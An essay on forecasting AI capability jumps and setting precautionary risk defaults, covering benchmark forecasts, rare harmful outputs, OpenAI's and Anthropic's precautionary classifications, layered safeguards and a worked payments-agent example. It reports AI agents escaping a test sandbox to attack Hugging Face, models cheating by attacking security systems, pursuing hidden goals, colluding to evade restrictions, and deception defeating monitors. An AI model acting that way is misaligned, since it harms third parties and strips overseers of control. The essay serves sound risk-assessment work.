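An assessor can also extrapolate from existing models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of doing this on 38 models, each time fitting a curve to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the model's score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points. For their own forecasts, the researchers chose a similar method based on ratings from people who compare models' answers, because those data were easier to get. Its typical error was 9.5 points.

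They then predicted scores for January 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They expected 55% for models in a simple set-up and 66% for the best set-ups. They expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Progress was much faster. *Section 3*, a set of second-hand notes on an Anthropic safety document, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is 23 points above the more optimistic forecast, and almost at the 90% mark five months before the interval began. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges and a different set-up, and a single miss can't show how often the method fails. But the method underestimated a potentially dangerous ability, by more than twice the typical error in the back-tests.

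Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Nearly all their data came from models that improved through more training, and developers had just begun to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of their back-tests looked only two months ahead. Their forecasts also depended heavily on the tools and prompts a model was given. They expected models in the best set-ups to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, around March 2026, and models in a simple set-up to reach it nearly two years later, in January 2028.

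Another promising method failed when reasoning models arrived. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to get more information from benchmarks that have become too easy. The researchers gave an AI judge pairs of correct solutions from different models and asked which solution showed more ability. They used these comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder problems half a year later. Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. The improvement was clearest in coding and hacking tasks.

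They then applied the method to mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models were coming out. The typical error was about 0.5 units on their ability scale for three models of the older type and about 2.5 units for five reasoning models, all of which the judge underestimated. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge reduced the error but did not remove it.

An assessor who had checked this method only on older models would have had no reason to doubt it. The assessor should treat a new training method as a scale-up, like the reactor's pressure increases, and count how many times the forecast has remained accurate after such a change.

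### Precursors inside the model

Changes inside a model might give warning even when its behaviour does not. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small language models would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence they have seen before. For example, a model that has read "A B" should predict "B" when it next sees "A". Researchers already knew that an internal component that looks back at the previous word tends to form before this ability appears.

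Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that went off when the precursor reached a fixed strength gave a median of 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of the training time. A rule based on the model's overall error predicted the order of the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used half the runs to set prediction intervals 300 steps wide, which correctly predicted when induction appeared in all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals also held in all 10 runs with a larger model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

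Howe then designed a test to make the alarm fail. In a new language, the precursor was useful on its own, but the set-up prevented the models from learning induction, so any alarm would be false. The alarm went off in all ten runs. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of induction in the model's behaviour, did not go off in any of the ten. By the 95% bound for clean records, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

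The length of the warning also varied. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the alarm and the ability grew to 2.27 times its previous length. The alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the ability. That pattern held in five further runs under new conditions, but a forecast based on a fixed warning of 975 steps would have been wrong.

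The precursor also appears before the ability in larger public models. In OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor was present after a billion words and word fragments of training, when the ability was still absent. But this evidence comes from one researcher's preprint about a simple ability with a known precursor. Nobody has shown a comparable internal signal for planning a cyberattack, so assessors of dangerous abilities cannot yet rely on one for warning.

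### Steady averages and sudden scores

AI progress can look smooth on a measure that combines many benchmarks but abrupt on a single benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-6 Astra was close to that trend, scoring 167 in September 2026 compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of about 16 points a year. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7% less than six months later.

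Both can be true because scores on a single benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, the shape Pimpale and colleagues fitted to their data. The score barely moves while the tasks are too hard for the model, climbs quickly once its ability is close to their difficulty, and flattens near the top. If most of the tasks are about equally hard, a modest gain in ability lets the model solve many of them at once. Averaging over many benchmarks of different difficulty smooths out these steep sections.

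ARC Prize saw something similar within individual games. Before releasing the benchmark, it expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. Instead, it found a "more binary-like pattern", in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The test's designers, who call Astra a "step-function change", had therefore misjudged how the ability would develop.

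An assessor who tested every new model would have had some warning, because ARC Prize recorded 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, about six weeks before Astra's result. An assessor who tested only in March and September would have seen scores go from 0.5% to 62.7%.

Capability thresholds usually concern particular abilities, so an index that stays on trend is weak evidence that none of those abilities has jumped. Even a perfect forecast of a score would not be a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which must also estimate who might misuse the ability, how the harm would happen and how severe it would be.

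### Failures that testing is too small to reveal

A system can begin to fail without gaining any ability, because more people use it. A model might refuse a dangerous request throughout testing and still comply once in a million attempts, which matters for a service that receives billions of queries. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 test queries without a failure are consistent with up to about 270 failures in 90,000 queries.

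In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same number of queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, even when it is tiny. This is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>. In their formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third.

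| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The model is the same throughout this table. More queries just make it more likely that one will be unusually effective.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so the misses could be severe. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, where the researchers sampled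 complete answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts extended to at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test used, and many services handle more than that. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for the system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure very small elicitation probabilities. This could improve the inputs to such a forecast but would not solve the problem of new kinds of query.

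### Failures that spread from narrow training

Fine-tuning can cause a more surprising failure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The failure is discontinuous, and a tester who checked only the quality of the code would miss it.

There may be a precursor here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Wang and colleagues (2026) could predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave by looking at internal features associated with personas, the characters a model can adopt. This check requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. They would also want someone to test it on models built to trigger false alarms, as Howe did for induction.

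Behavioural tests can help compare models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 leading models for risky behaviour and compared the scores with how often each model failed in test scenarios, for example by pursuing a hidden goal or working with other AI systems to get around a restriction. The correlation was 0.84, although with only 13 models the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The scores can show which models deserve more scrutiny, but they can't predict when a model will fail, and the tests cover only scenarios that somebody thought of. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in ways that the test plans had not anticipated.

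### How much warning to expect

How much warning people get depends mainly on whether someone has identified the ability or failure in advance and can measure something that changes before it appears.

| What might cross a threshold | Best available warning | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, averaged over many tasks | Months or years, from a steady trend | Doesn't show which ability will arrive next |
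| Score on a known benchmark | Months, with a typical error of 8 to 10 points in back-tests | New training methods and better set-ups |
| Simple ability with a known internal precursor | About 15% of training time, in small models | Precursors that form for other reasons |
| Rare harmful answer to a familiar kind of query | A forecast within a factor of ten about 72% of the time | New kinds of query, or far greater use |
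| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Internal features, for those with access | Causes that leave no known internal sign |
| Ability or failure that nobody has thought to test | None | |

An assessor can get better warning on known benchmarks with little effort by testing every new version in the strongest set-up users could assemble, and by measuring partial as well as complete success. A model that fails all ten steps of a task is probably further from the threshold than one that completes eight and then fails, although both score zero when only complete success counts.

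No such improvement is available for a threshold that nobody can measure yet. Reassuring results on other tests provide little evidence about how close a model is to it, so some developers take the precaution of classifying a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it has the ability.

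## Set the default for an AI system

Leading AI developers rarely publish a probability for a sudden failure. When they can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, they usually apply the safeguards meant for models that have.

OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for classifying dangerous abilities, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the matching safeguards, which included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted one employee as saying it would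 have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them.

This kind of default is an assumed failure. OpenAI assumed that the model could help a novice, as a structural engineer assumes that a column is missing, and designed the safeguards for that case. It didn't have to decide whether the chance was 2% or 40%.

### From default to finding

A year later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

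Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. OpenAI still acted on it. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent.

OpenAI had better evidence in less than four weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control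 of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then replaced the default with a finding that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to be designated at that level.

The default for biology has lasted longer. OpenAI gave the same reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High, and in August 2026 it was still "treating" new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Readers can't tell from that wording whether the label is a precaution or a test result. If a developer records which it is, with the date, it's easier to notice a default that nobody has revisited.

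Precautionary classification has drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt people doing legitimate work, including those defending their own systems.

The rule also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests for the ability. A developer could run a few weak tests, find nothing, and declare the model safe. Conversely, if the tests have become so easy that every new model scores close to 100%, developers can't rule the ability out for any of them, and the classification no longer helps to tell models apart. A developer can limit both problems by stating in advance which result, in which set-up, would count as ruling the ability out.

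### Anthropic's defaults

Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It had not concluded that the model could do this.

Anthropic now relies more on written arguments about its overall risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes likelihoods in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have an unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a broad tendency to pursue harmful aims. It gives four reasons, drawn from earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the training process and alignment test results. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

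How well four such reasons support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each of the other three cuts the odds to a third. If those three are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If they share one assumption, such as that tests would reveal a misaligned model, they count as a single reason and the chance is about 8%. Because Anthropic states the risk only in words, a reader can't check which of these it has in mind. Anthropic does acknowledge as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

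Outsiders disagree about how much protection this approach offers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR, which tests AI models, questioned the method behind the risk report but agreed that the risk is low. The post also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, failing to rule out a danger now triggers less automatically than it did for Opus 4.

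In November 2026, Anthropic set a default for models that did not yet exist. One of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that a day later, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

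Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgement is about a model and the other is about where the research is going. The judgement about the research is the more useful default for a threshold that concerns the pace of research, because testing the latest model can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. However, outsiders can check less of that judgement, because they can't test models that Anthropic has not built yet.

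Anthropic has since taken precautions that apply to its development process more than to any one model. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it to help develop its successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Anthropic can set a waiting period without estimating how likely a sudden change is, but the wait helps only with problems that show up within 14 days.

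### The European safety margin

The European Union asks AI developers to include a safety margin when they judge risks, but doesn't say how large it should be. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code divides each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

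The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment and for safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. It must also cover errors in the assessment, for instance because testers did not get the model's best performance or similar assessments have been inaccurate. The developer explains the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, so somebody outside the company can challenge it.

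The reference to past accuracy suggests basing the margin on past forecast errors. Suppose a tier begins when a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's worst forecast so far was 23 percentage points too low, about as far as one published forecast missed on a similar benchmark. The developer could then apply that tier's safeguards once a model solves 37% of the tasks. NASA's margin ratios are based on the same reasoning, applied to probabilities instead of test scores.

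The code doesn't require developers to do this. It accepts estimates as loose as "moderate" or "critical", and two developers could both comply with very different margins. Its recital on the precautionary principle is more specific. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, developers should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. Anthropic did something close to this in November.

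### Which engineering conventions carry over

NASA's margin ratios do not carry over directly, even if an AI developer recognises its own novel designs and tight schedules in NASA's table. The ratios multiply the result of a full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and no AI developer has published one. According to Touzet and colleagues, published risk scenarios for AI tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm.

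Touzet and colleagues propose building the missing risk models. Analysts would map each path to harm step by step, then estimate how likely and how severe each step is, using structured interviews with experts where there are no data. They stress that the steps may depend on each other. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a criminal gets past the model's refusals, a monitor misses the attack and the target is poorly protected, and each of these has a probability of 10%. The attack's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 if the steps are independent, but 1 in 200 if half of the tricks that get past the refusals also get past the monitor.

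In one version of the proposal, independent experts would audit the developer's model and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance. Analysts have no basis yet for a margin ratio for AI, but after some years they could calculate one by comparing early AI risk models with what happened.

Claim limits have a similar problem, because they are based on experience with a class of systems. AI developers replace their models within months and often change the training method too, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next. Verification can't easily replace that experience, because of the gap in knowledge about machine-learned systems that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

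The burden of proof behind a claim limit may be easier to transfer to AI. The UK's nuclear regulator won't normally credit a computer-based system with a failure probability below about 0.3 without special evidence. An assessor could apply the same rule to an AI safeguard, as long as everyone understands that the figure is a borrowed convention. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The safeguard therefore failed 8.5% of the time for Astra and 41% for Sol, and Sol's rate is worse than the nuclear default. The test overstates how often Sol would fail in ordinary use, because the requests were attempts to defeat the safeguard.

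The practice of assuming failure transfers best to AI systems because it requires knowing only which safeguards would stand in a model's way, not why the model might suddenly misbehave. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes four layers of protection and intends the others to prevent or limit harm if one fails. During training, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

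OpenAI learned in July 2026 not to rely on sandboxing alone. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using for its public products would have stopped them. If so, the test lacked protection that OpenAI already had. An assessor can find this kind of failure by listing which safeguards are switched on in each environment.

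OpenAI then ran what amounts to a robustness scenario, giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could be tempted to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The other safeguards could observe but not intervene, so only the model's own restraint could prevent an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Even if a model made no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%, and it might behave better if it recognised the test.

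#### When the layers are not independent

An assessor can assume that layers of protection fail one at a time only if they can list the layers and show that they fail separately. AI safeguards often fail together. OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out. If a model began to deceive people, its alignment and the monitor that relies on its honesty could therefore fail at the same time. The assessor should remove both in the same test.

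Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a "guard" when engineers can give only weak assurance about a component. A guard is a separate, simpler part that checks the component's actions while it runs and can block them. When they reviewed company and government frameworks in 2024, they found little beyond testing the model and then adjusting it, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's layers partly address this criticism, but a monitor that is an AI model is still hard to verify.

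Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that safety depends on where a system operates, and the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know where that will be. A company that gives a model access to its own servers knows much more about what could go wrong there. It should therefore set its own default, even if the developer has already classified the model.

### Different comparison groups, very different answers

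An assessor without a PRA could instead start from the total risk, as NASA researchers have suggested for rockets, by asking how often systems of the same type fail. For advanced AI, the answer depends mostly on which systems count as the same type.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected comparison groups for AI that is more capable than people. Depending on how he combined them, he estimated a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that such AI causes human extinction by 2070. His separate range of 5% to 60% is the share of humanity's resources that such AI would control, not a probability of catastrophe. The table gives his weighted averages for a 50-year period.

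| Comparison group | What he estimated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.0718% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% |

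The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, partly because the rows count different events, such as product recalls and extinctions. But the figures for inventions and for known threats both concern human extinction, and they still differ by a factor of about 730.

The estimate from inventions also depends on how one counts them. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's prior, and his results run from 0.61% to 6.33%. By the formula for a clean record, 81 harmless inventions would give 0.61%. Grouping the same inventions into seven categories would give 6.25%.

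Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers it as a starting point. He answers the objection that each side will pick the group that suits it by saying that some groups are more plausible than others, and that the list at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The range can also settle some decisions. If a precaution would break even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, every figure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 supports it. If it would break even at 1%, the range doesn't settle the decision, because 1% falls inside it.

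These figures concern human extinction over half a century, caused by systems that were hypothetical when Freitas-Groff wrote, so none of them belongs in the risk assessment for a particular product. A company deciding whether to give an agent more access has a much closer comparison group in the agent's own record of scale-ups, though that record is short.

### Hard guarantees or no number

Such wide ranges lead some people to reject default estimates for AI altogether, and some of them argue that AI needs hard guarantees instead. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events that must never happen. They want the same for AI, and they call for research into provably safe systems because developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models they don't fully understand.

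"Guaranteed safe" AI is a proposed approach with three components: a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a program that verifies that the AI system stays within the safe limits. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it better than most proposals, but object that it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. A proof that the system follows its safety rules doesn't protect against hazards the rules omit. The approach does too little to identify hazards and check that the rules cover them, which is where modern aircraft have failed.

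Others would accept an assessment in words but no number, because a figure like 5% looks like a measurement and people will soon forget that somebody made it up. That danger is real, but a company that gives an agent more access without estimating the risk is still acting as if the risk were below the break-even point. Without a stated estimate, nobody can check or correct that assumption.

The case for guarantees is strongest for enormous losses, where the break-even test is little help. For a bounded loss, an assessor can use a default risk estimate for the model and ask for a guarantee only for a small, simple guard.

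### A worked example

Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems. The agent can change only test servers, and the company wants to let it change live ones. The company defined a scale-up in advance as any new version of the model or new type of permission. The agent has gone through six scale-ups and completed 500 test tasks after each, for a total of 3,000, without doing damage. An outage of more than four hours would count as serious harm and cost $40 million.

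Laplace's formula, applied to the 3,000 tasks, gives a 1 in 3,002 chance that the next task goes wrong under the present permissions. The tasks provide little evidence about live servers and are mainly useful for showing how closely the company checked each scale-up. If a scale-up had created a fault that appears once in 100 tasks, 500 tasks would almost certainly have revealed it. They would have had only about a 40% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 1,000.

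For the next scale-up, the relevant record is six successes out of six. Laplace's formula puts the chance that it crosses a threshold at 1/8, or 12.5%. Jeffreys's formula gives 0.5/7, or about 7%, and the 95% upper bound is about 39%.

Crossing a threshold need not cause serious harm, since the new behaviour may be harmless or the existing safeguards may contain it. The company assumes a 5% chance that it does. The default risk estimate is then:

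- With Laplace's formula: 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.625%, or 1 in 160
- With the upper bound, as a precautionary default: 0.39 × 0.05 = about 2%, or 1 in 51

If the company had used the figure for the next task instead, it would have got 0.05/3,002, or about 1 in 60,000.

The company could require a person to approve every change to live records. This would cost $100,000, and the company expects it to prevent the outage. The break-even probability is 100,000/40,000,000, or 0.25%. Both defaults are above this, so the approval step is worth the money. If it prevented only half of such outages, the break-even probability would be 0.5%, still below the default from Laplace's formula.

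#### Assume that each safeguard fails

The company can also test the design without these probabilities by assuming that the agent has crossed a threshold and starts corrupting customer records. A monitor, another AI model, stops the agent after 5 minutes, and the company needs 2 hours to restore the records from backups. If the monitor misses the problem, staff learn about it from customers after 3 hours. Without usable backups, rebuilding the records takes 12 hours.

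| What has failed | Outage without approval step | Outage with approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 h 5 min | None |
| Monitor | 5 h | None |
| Backups | 12 h 5 min | None |
| Approval step | Not applicable | 2 h 5 min |
| Approval step and monitor | Not applicable | 5 h |

Without the approval step, the design exceeds the four-hour limit if either the monitor or the backups fail. With it, the design passes every test of a single failure. The last row matters if the person approving a change sees only the agent's description of it and the monitor relies on the same description, because one misleading description would then defeat both.

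Showing the person the actual commands would help separate the two. The company could also add a guard, an ordinary program that halts any change affecting more than 1,000 records in a minute, regardless of the agent's explanation. If the guard acts within a minute, the outage in the last row falls to about 2 hours. Engineers know how to specify and test such a program, so a conventional claim limit can apply to it even though none exists for the agent. The guard and the backups must be outside the agent's permissions, or the agent could disable them.

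#### The input that decides the answer

The 5% figure is the least well-supported number in the calculation, and it affects the default risk estimate more than the choice of statistical method does. The table gives the estimate for different values of this figure and different methods. The approval step is worthwhile wherever the estimate is above 0.25%.

| Chance of crossing a threshold | 1% chance of harm if crossed | 5% | 20% |
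|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, 7.1% | 0.07% | 0.36% | 1.4% |
| Laplace, 12.5% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| 95% upper bound, 39% | 0.39% | 2.0% | 7.9% |

If the chance of harm is 5% or 20%, all three methods support the approval step, so choosing between Jeffreys and Laplace doesn't change the decision. At 1%, only the upper bound supports it. With Laplace's formula, the decision changes when the chance of harm falls below 2%. The cost of an outage matters just as much in principle. If an outage cost $10 million, the break-even point would be 1%, and the default from Laplace's formula would fall below it. But the company can estimate that cost from its own accounts.

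More uneventful scale-ups would be a slow way to change the answer. If the chance of harm stays at 5%, the company would need 19 in total, 13 more than it has, before the estimate from Laplace's formula fell below 0.25%.

The payments company could learn about the 5% sooner by testing the safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment and reach the internet. The company could likewise have a red team of people or models act as an agent that has crossed a threshold and try to cause an outage while the monitor and backups are running. If 149 independent attempts all failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds would be just under 2%.

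That result would justify a lower figure only if the red team is at least as capable as the agent might suddenly become. A real agent could also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. The company would therefore have to show that the first failed attempt leads someone to shut the agent down.

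## Check the default for excess and revise it

The payments company's default of 0.63% is the product of two uncertain estimates, the chance that its agent crosses a threshold and the chance that crossing one causes serious harm. Using the most cautious value considered for each gives 7.9%, nearly 13 times as much. Each cautious value seems reasonable alone, but multiplying them adds more caution than most readers would notice.

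### How caution compounds

Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, each with a 5% chance of being more than three times its median. Assessors often describe the factors in such a product with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve.

If the assessor sets every factor at its 95th percentile, the estimate is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times the median risk. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the assessor can find the estimate's percentile. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the five choices add up to 5 × 1.645, or about 8.2, standard deviations of a single factor. But the sum of five independent factors has a standard deviation only √5, or about 2.24, times that of one factor, because some factors will be low when others are high. Dividing 8.2 by 2.24 puts the estimate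 about 3.7 standard deviations above the middle, near the 99.99th percentile. The chance of underestimating the risk is therefore about 1 in 8,500, rather than the 1 in 20 the assessor wanted.

| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Estimate ÷ median risk | True 95th percentile ÷ median risk | Percentile of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95th |
| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 99th |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 99.8th |
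| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 99.99th |

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures the effect by the estimate's percentile and by the ratio of the estimate to the risk at the percentile the assessor intended. With five factors, that ratio is 243/11.7, or about 21. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that caution compounds dramatically in some cases but much less in others.

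The size of the effect depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen, as Bogen (1994) explains in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. Suppose one of the five factors is as uncertain as before, but the other four each have only a 5% chance of being more than 10% above their medians. The estimate is then at about the 98.5th percentile and is only 1.4 times the true 95th percentile. If all five factors always rose and fell together, there would be no compounding.

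An assessor can avoid the problem by calculating the distribution of the whole product and choosing a percentile from that. If this is too much work, recalculating the default with average values for every input will at least show how much caution the default contains.

### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that conservative estimates exaggerate risks unevenly, and exaggerate the least understood risks most. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking of hazards would still be correct, but uneven exaggeration can reverse it. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the assessor overstates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. A regulator who restricts B may drive people to use A, and so increase the harm.

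Choosing the highest plausible value inflates the estimated risk of a chemical far more than that of a car accident. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest resulting risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. By contrast, people arguing about air bags in cars considered estimates of lives saved far apart if they differed by a factor of two.

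Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example from 1985, when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. Critics feared that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers to people exposed to less than a thousandth as much. Its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The comparison was therefore biased towards keeping the lead. The EPA still reduced it, because even the inflated estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, while lead was possibly causing 5,000 deaths a year.

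*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) examined 141 hazardous-waste sites in Superfund, the US clean-up programme. It replaced the EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentrations, length of exposure and how much people swallowed with averages, and left the other values unchanged. The cautious values gave risk estimates 27 times higher than the averages did. With the averages, clean-up would have become discretionary at more than 40% of the sites that required it. Three factors that were each three times too high would together produce a 27-fold difference.

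These results show that cautious inputs can change decisions, but they don't show that the sites were safe. Average values can also understate a risk if the assessment leaves something out. Finkel points out in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* that risk assessments commonly ignored some indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer.

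### Who should add the caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser want assessors to report the expected risk and leave the caution to the decision-maker. Suppose one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000 people a year. The second chemical's expected risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000 a year, so anyone choosing between them should prefer it. An assessor who reported only the worst case would steer people towards the first chemical, which has twice the expected risk.

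According to the Cato Institute, the US government's Regulatory Program for 1990 similarly described the size of a safety margin as a value judgement for risk managers to make, and objected to hiding such margins in scientific assessments.

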